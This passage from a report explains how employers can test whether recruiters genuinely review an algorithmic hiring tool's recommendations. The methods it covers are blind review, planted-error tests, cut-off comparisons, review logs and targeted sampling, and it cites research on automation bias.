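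Recruiters kept their own decision in 9 of 24 disagreements with the algorithm in this test, but they seem to do so in only about one in twelve during ordinary review. Writing down a first decision may make people readier to defend it. Recording a decision first is therefore a poor way to measure ordinary behaviour, though it may be a good way to work. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests it for tasks that are not urgent, to help detect automation bias.

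Blind review is the second form of proof that Todolí Signes proposed. Here it is applied only to a sample, so the other 1,400 rejections remain as automated as before.

### Planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures how often recruiters catch wrong recommendations. Over two months, the company mixes 40 recommendations it knows are wrong with the real ones. All 40 are recommendations to reject someone who should get an interview. Recruiters correct 10 of them, a catch rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%.

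If recruiters catch real mistakes at the same 25% rate as planted ones, and all 16 of their real overrides were right, the tool wrongly rejected about 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64 people (range about 40 to 113), or 4% of the 1,600. The panel's blind-review finding of 14 in 200 implies at least 112. The difference would make sense if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones.

The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A recruiter who overrode a quarter of all recommendations at random would also correct about 10 of the 40. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, and the usual measure in that field combines both rates:

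*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Random overriding gives a *d′* of 0. For the parcel company, *h* is 25% and *f* is at most about 1%, so *d′* is at least −0.67 + 2.33, or about 1.7. Its recruiters can tell good recommendations from bad ones fairly well, but override only when they are very sure. A low *d′* would call for training or better information, but a reluctance to override may reflect what recruiters expect to happen to them afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the influences on how people interpret warning signs.

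People may also notice a mistake and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. An employer that counts only changed decisions would miss doubts like these, so recruiters need a way to flag a doubtful recommendation without overturning it.

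Realistic mistakes are difficult to design. If all 40 planted mistakes involve a forklift certificate that the tool overlooked, the test measures only how well recruiters spot certificates. Some mistakes should be subtler, such as a career changer whose experience the tool undervalued, and the company should report results for the two kinds separately. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one of its studies, people missed over half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one, and pooling more people's judgments made the result worse. Planting 40 mistakes in 100 files would therefore inflate the catch rate, while planting them in 1,600 files would be closer to real work.

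Adding reviewers can reduce the share of mistakes caught if they decide by majority vote. If three recruiters each independently catch 25% of mistakes, a majority vote catches only about 16%. Letting any one of them overturn a rejection catches 58%, but with more false alarms.

The company must not attach a false rejection to a real applicant's live application. It can use invented applications, or anonymised copies of old ones on which a panel has agreed. The software should intercept these files after the recruiter's decision so that they don't trigger letters or take up interview slots. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only where this doesn't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. It also describes an established model from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they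 missed one. *Human review*, by the UK regulator (the ICO), lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

Recruiters should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. Knowing about the tests probably makes them more careful, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) warns that an experiment's design can itself change people's decisions. The 25% may therefore overstate the share of mistakes recruiters caught before the company announced the tests. As long as the tests continue, the extra care benefits applicants.

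If the vendor reports a fault that gave some past applicants the wrong score, the employer can check how recruiters handled those files instead of planting wrong scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study of a child welfare hotline where staff followed the algorithm less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

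The same paper's experiment offers another method. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to 73% of 19,545 college applicants, and randomly chose which score admissions officers saw. Where the scores differed, the university admitted applicants 0.4 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the university admitted only about 4% of this group, so the data do not rule out a relative increase of around a quarter. An employer could copy the design when its vendor replaces one version of a tool with another of similar accuracy, because no applicant would get a score that the employer knew to be worse.

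### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

If the company stored its scores, it can run a further test on past decisions. Suppose the cut-off for the label is 60, and recruiters invited 3% of the applicants who scored 58 or 59 and 55% of those who scored 60 or 61. The two groups should be about equally suitable, so recruiters who relied on the applications alone would have invited similar shares of both. The 52-point difference estimates how much the label changed decisions. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42 to 62 points.

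Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The full version fits a trend to the invitation rate on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two trends at a score of 60, so that the ordinary advantage of a slightly higher score doesn't inflate the result.

The method works only if nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off. If the software also moves everyone below 60 to a separate page, the jump includes the effect of that page. The method also requires that applicants and staff cannot control the score precisely. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) notes that some manipulation is tolerable. However, an interviewer who can adjust ratings until the total reaches exactly 60 would invalidate the comparison.

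The company also needs the scores that recruiters saw. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this can require extra data collection. When a score changes over time, the analyst has to choose which value to use. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses this for hospital alerts, where the highest score during a stay shows whether a patient ever crossed the threshold. An applicant who reached a threshold of 60 on a third attempt may differ from one who reached it on the first, so an employer would do better to include only applicants who took the test once.

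Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, applied the method to about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with a risk score below 14. Judges decided not to require it 12.7 percentage points more often just below 14 than at 14. But at 14 the risk label also changed from "moderate" to "high", and previous felony convictions became more common. Albright therefore subtracted the 6.5-point difference that existed before the recommendations were introduced. After a further adjustment for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased decisions not to require money bail by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

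Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a judge's mistake to whoever designed the recommendation. A jump in a company's data could likewise come from fear of blame rather than trust in the tool.

The result also doesn't show how recruiters treated applicants who scored 20 or 95. A recruiter who read two borderline applications carefully, found them equal and let the label break the tie would contribute to the jump too. The jump is therefore much better evidence that the tool influenced decisions than that nobody considered the applications. Whether the tool influenced decisions matters under Colorado's rules and in the SCHUFA case.

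### Review time and opened files

To interpret the review times in its logs, the company could ask an experienced recruiter to decide on 30 applications as fast as they responsibly can. If the quickest decision takes 25 seconds, a reviewer who approves after six seconds probably did not read the application properly.

Spending more time on a file does not prove that a reviewer exercised judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks while researchers recorded their clicks, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed faults that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks, or found evidence of the fault and misread it. An employer that tracked its recruiters' eye movements would intrude heavily on them and still not know whether they had understood what they read.

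Logs are more useful when combined with planted errors. Suppose recruiters missed the errors in 30 of 40 planted files, and the logs show that they never opened 24 of those 30. They corrected 10 of the 16 files they did open, or 63%. The main problem is unopened files, so the company should look at workloads first. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. If the recruiters had opened all 40 files and still missed 30 errors, better training would probably help more than extra time.

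### Targets and their side effects

Once an override rate appears in a management report, somebody will probably propose a target for it. Recruiters could meet such a target, or a legal minimum, with arbitrary overrides. To override 5% of recommended rejections, the parcel company's recruiters would have to invite 64 more people, and because the number of interviews is fixed, 64 others would lose their places.

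Research on judges suggests that extra overrides would often make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A quota for overrides would push every reviewer to override more. An employer would gain more by finding out what its best reviewers do differently.

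Setting a target for the planted-error test would have a similar effect. Recruiters paid a bonus for catching mistakes would become suspicious of every recommendation, so they would flag more of the correct recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones.

Monitoring can also reduce overrides. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally required to review each notice, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees skipped the review. An employer that wants reliable results should drop any speed target that makes careful review impossible.

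A higher override rate is not necessarily fairer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research by Albright in which Kentucky judges were more likely to replace the recommended default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. It also cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using their own judgment narrowed the gap between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. An employer that compares overrides between applicant groups should include the blind sample, because any bias there is the recruiters' own.

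### Choosing which cases to review

An employer that cannot review everyone properly might send recruiters the cases where mistakes are most likely. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes finding these cases by scoring each applicant twice, the second time with the inputs for sex, race and age set to those of the advantaged group, and ranking decisions by how far the score moves. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for random review or review by group membership. For the parcel company, 5% of the recommended rejections would be 80 files.

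Those results look better than they are. Barach counts a rejected applicant as harmed if the second score would have let them through, so the method looks for mistakes that fit its own definition. It would not find a forklift driver who was rejected because the tool missed their certificate. The data were public census and criminal justice records, not job applications, and Barach built the models that the method audited. Finding 80% of the harmed applicants required reviewing 34% of all decisions. To use the method, employers would also need data on applicants' ethnicity.

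A tool can also decline to make a recommendation. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a system that defers when an interview answer contains too little evidence, or when rewording the answer changes the result. On 216 synthetic answers, it made recommendations for 85%, and 3.8% of these disagreed with the reference judgments. A simpler version made recommendations for 93%, with 4.5% disagreement. The rewording check deferred 11 additional answers, but the system's judgments on 10 of them already matched the reference. If the reference judgments, which Alsayed prepared with AI help, were right, reviewers would have spent nearly all their time on these 11 answers checking recommendations that needed no correction.

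When a tool defers a case to a person, it should also withhold its recommendation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and was wrong 76 times. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Without a recommendation there is nothing to override, so the employer should count deferred cases separately. It should also keep the override rate for targeted cases separate from the general rate, because it can infer very little about the other 1,520 files from 20 overrides in 80 suspicious ones.

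A random sample is still necessary alongside the targeted one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. Even when AI flagged all the errors it could detect, only 21 reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 27 when ordinary review was added, because some kinds of error never produce a flag.

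### An order of tests for large and small employers

A large employer should start with its logs, which it may already have. If they show that recruiters never opened most of the rejected applications, it can fix that before paying for a more elaborate test. It should then run the cut-off comparison, if there is a real cut-off and at least about 100 applicants close to it on each side.

Blind review should follow. Reviewing 250 applications at five minutes each takes about 21 hours. The company can then base realistic planted errors on the disagreements that a panel resolves in the applicants' favour. The planted-error test comes last because it needs the most preparation, including talks with worker representatives. The company should repeat the blind review after a major software update and whenever it changes workloads or how the screen displays scores.

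A small employer with 60 applicants and one recruiter cannot learn much from statistics. It also cannot easily plant errors, because the person planting them may also be the reviewer. But reading 60 applications at five minutes each takes five hours, so the recruiter can decide on every one before looking at the score, record that decision, and then treat the score as a second opinion. Every case is then a blind review, and the record builds up from year to year.

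If even that takes too long, a colleague could read ten randomly chosen rejections blind in each round. If the true disagreement rate is 12%, ten files will contain no disagreement 28% of the time, so one sample without disagreement is weak evidence that disagreement is rare. A single clear mistake is still worth following up, starting with other applicants the tool rejected for the same reason.
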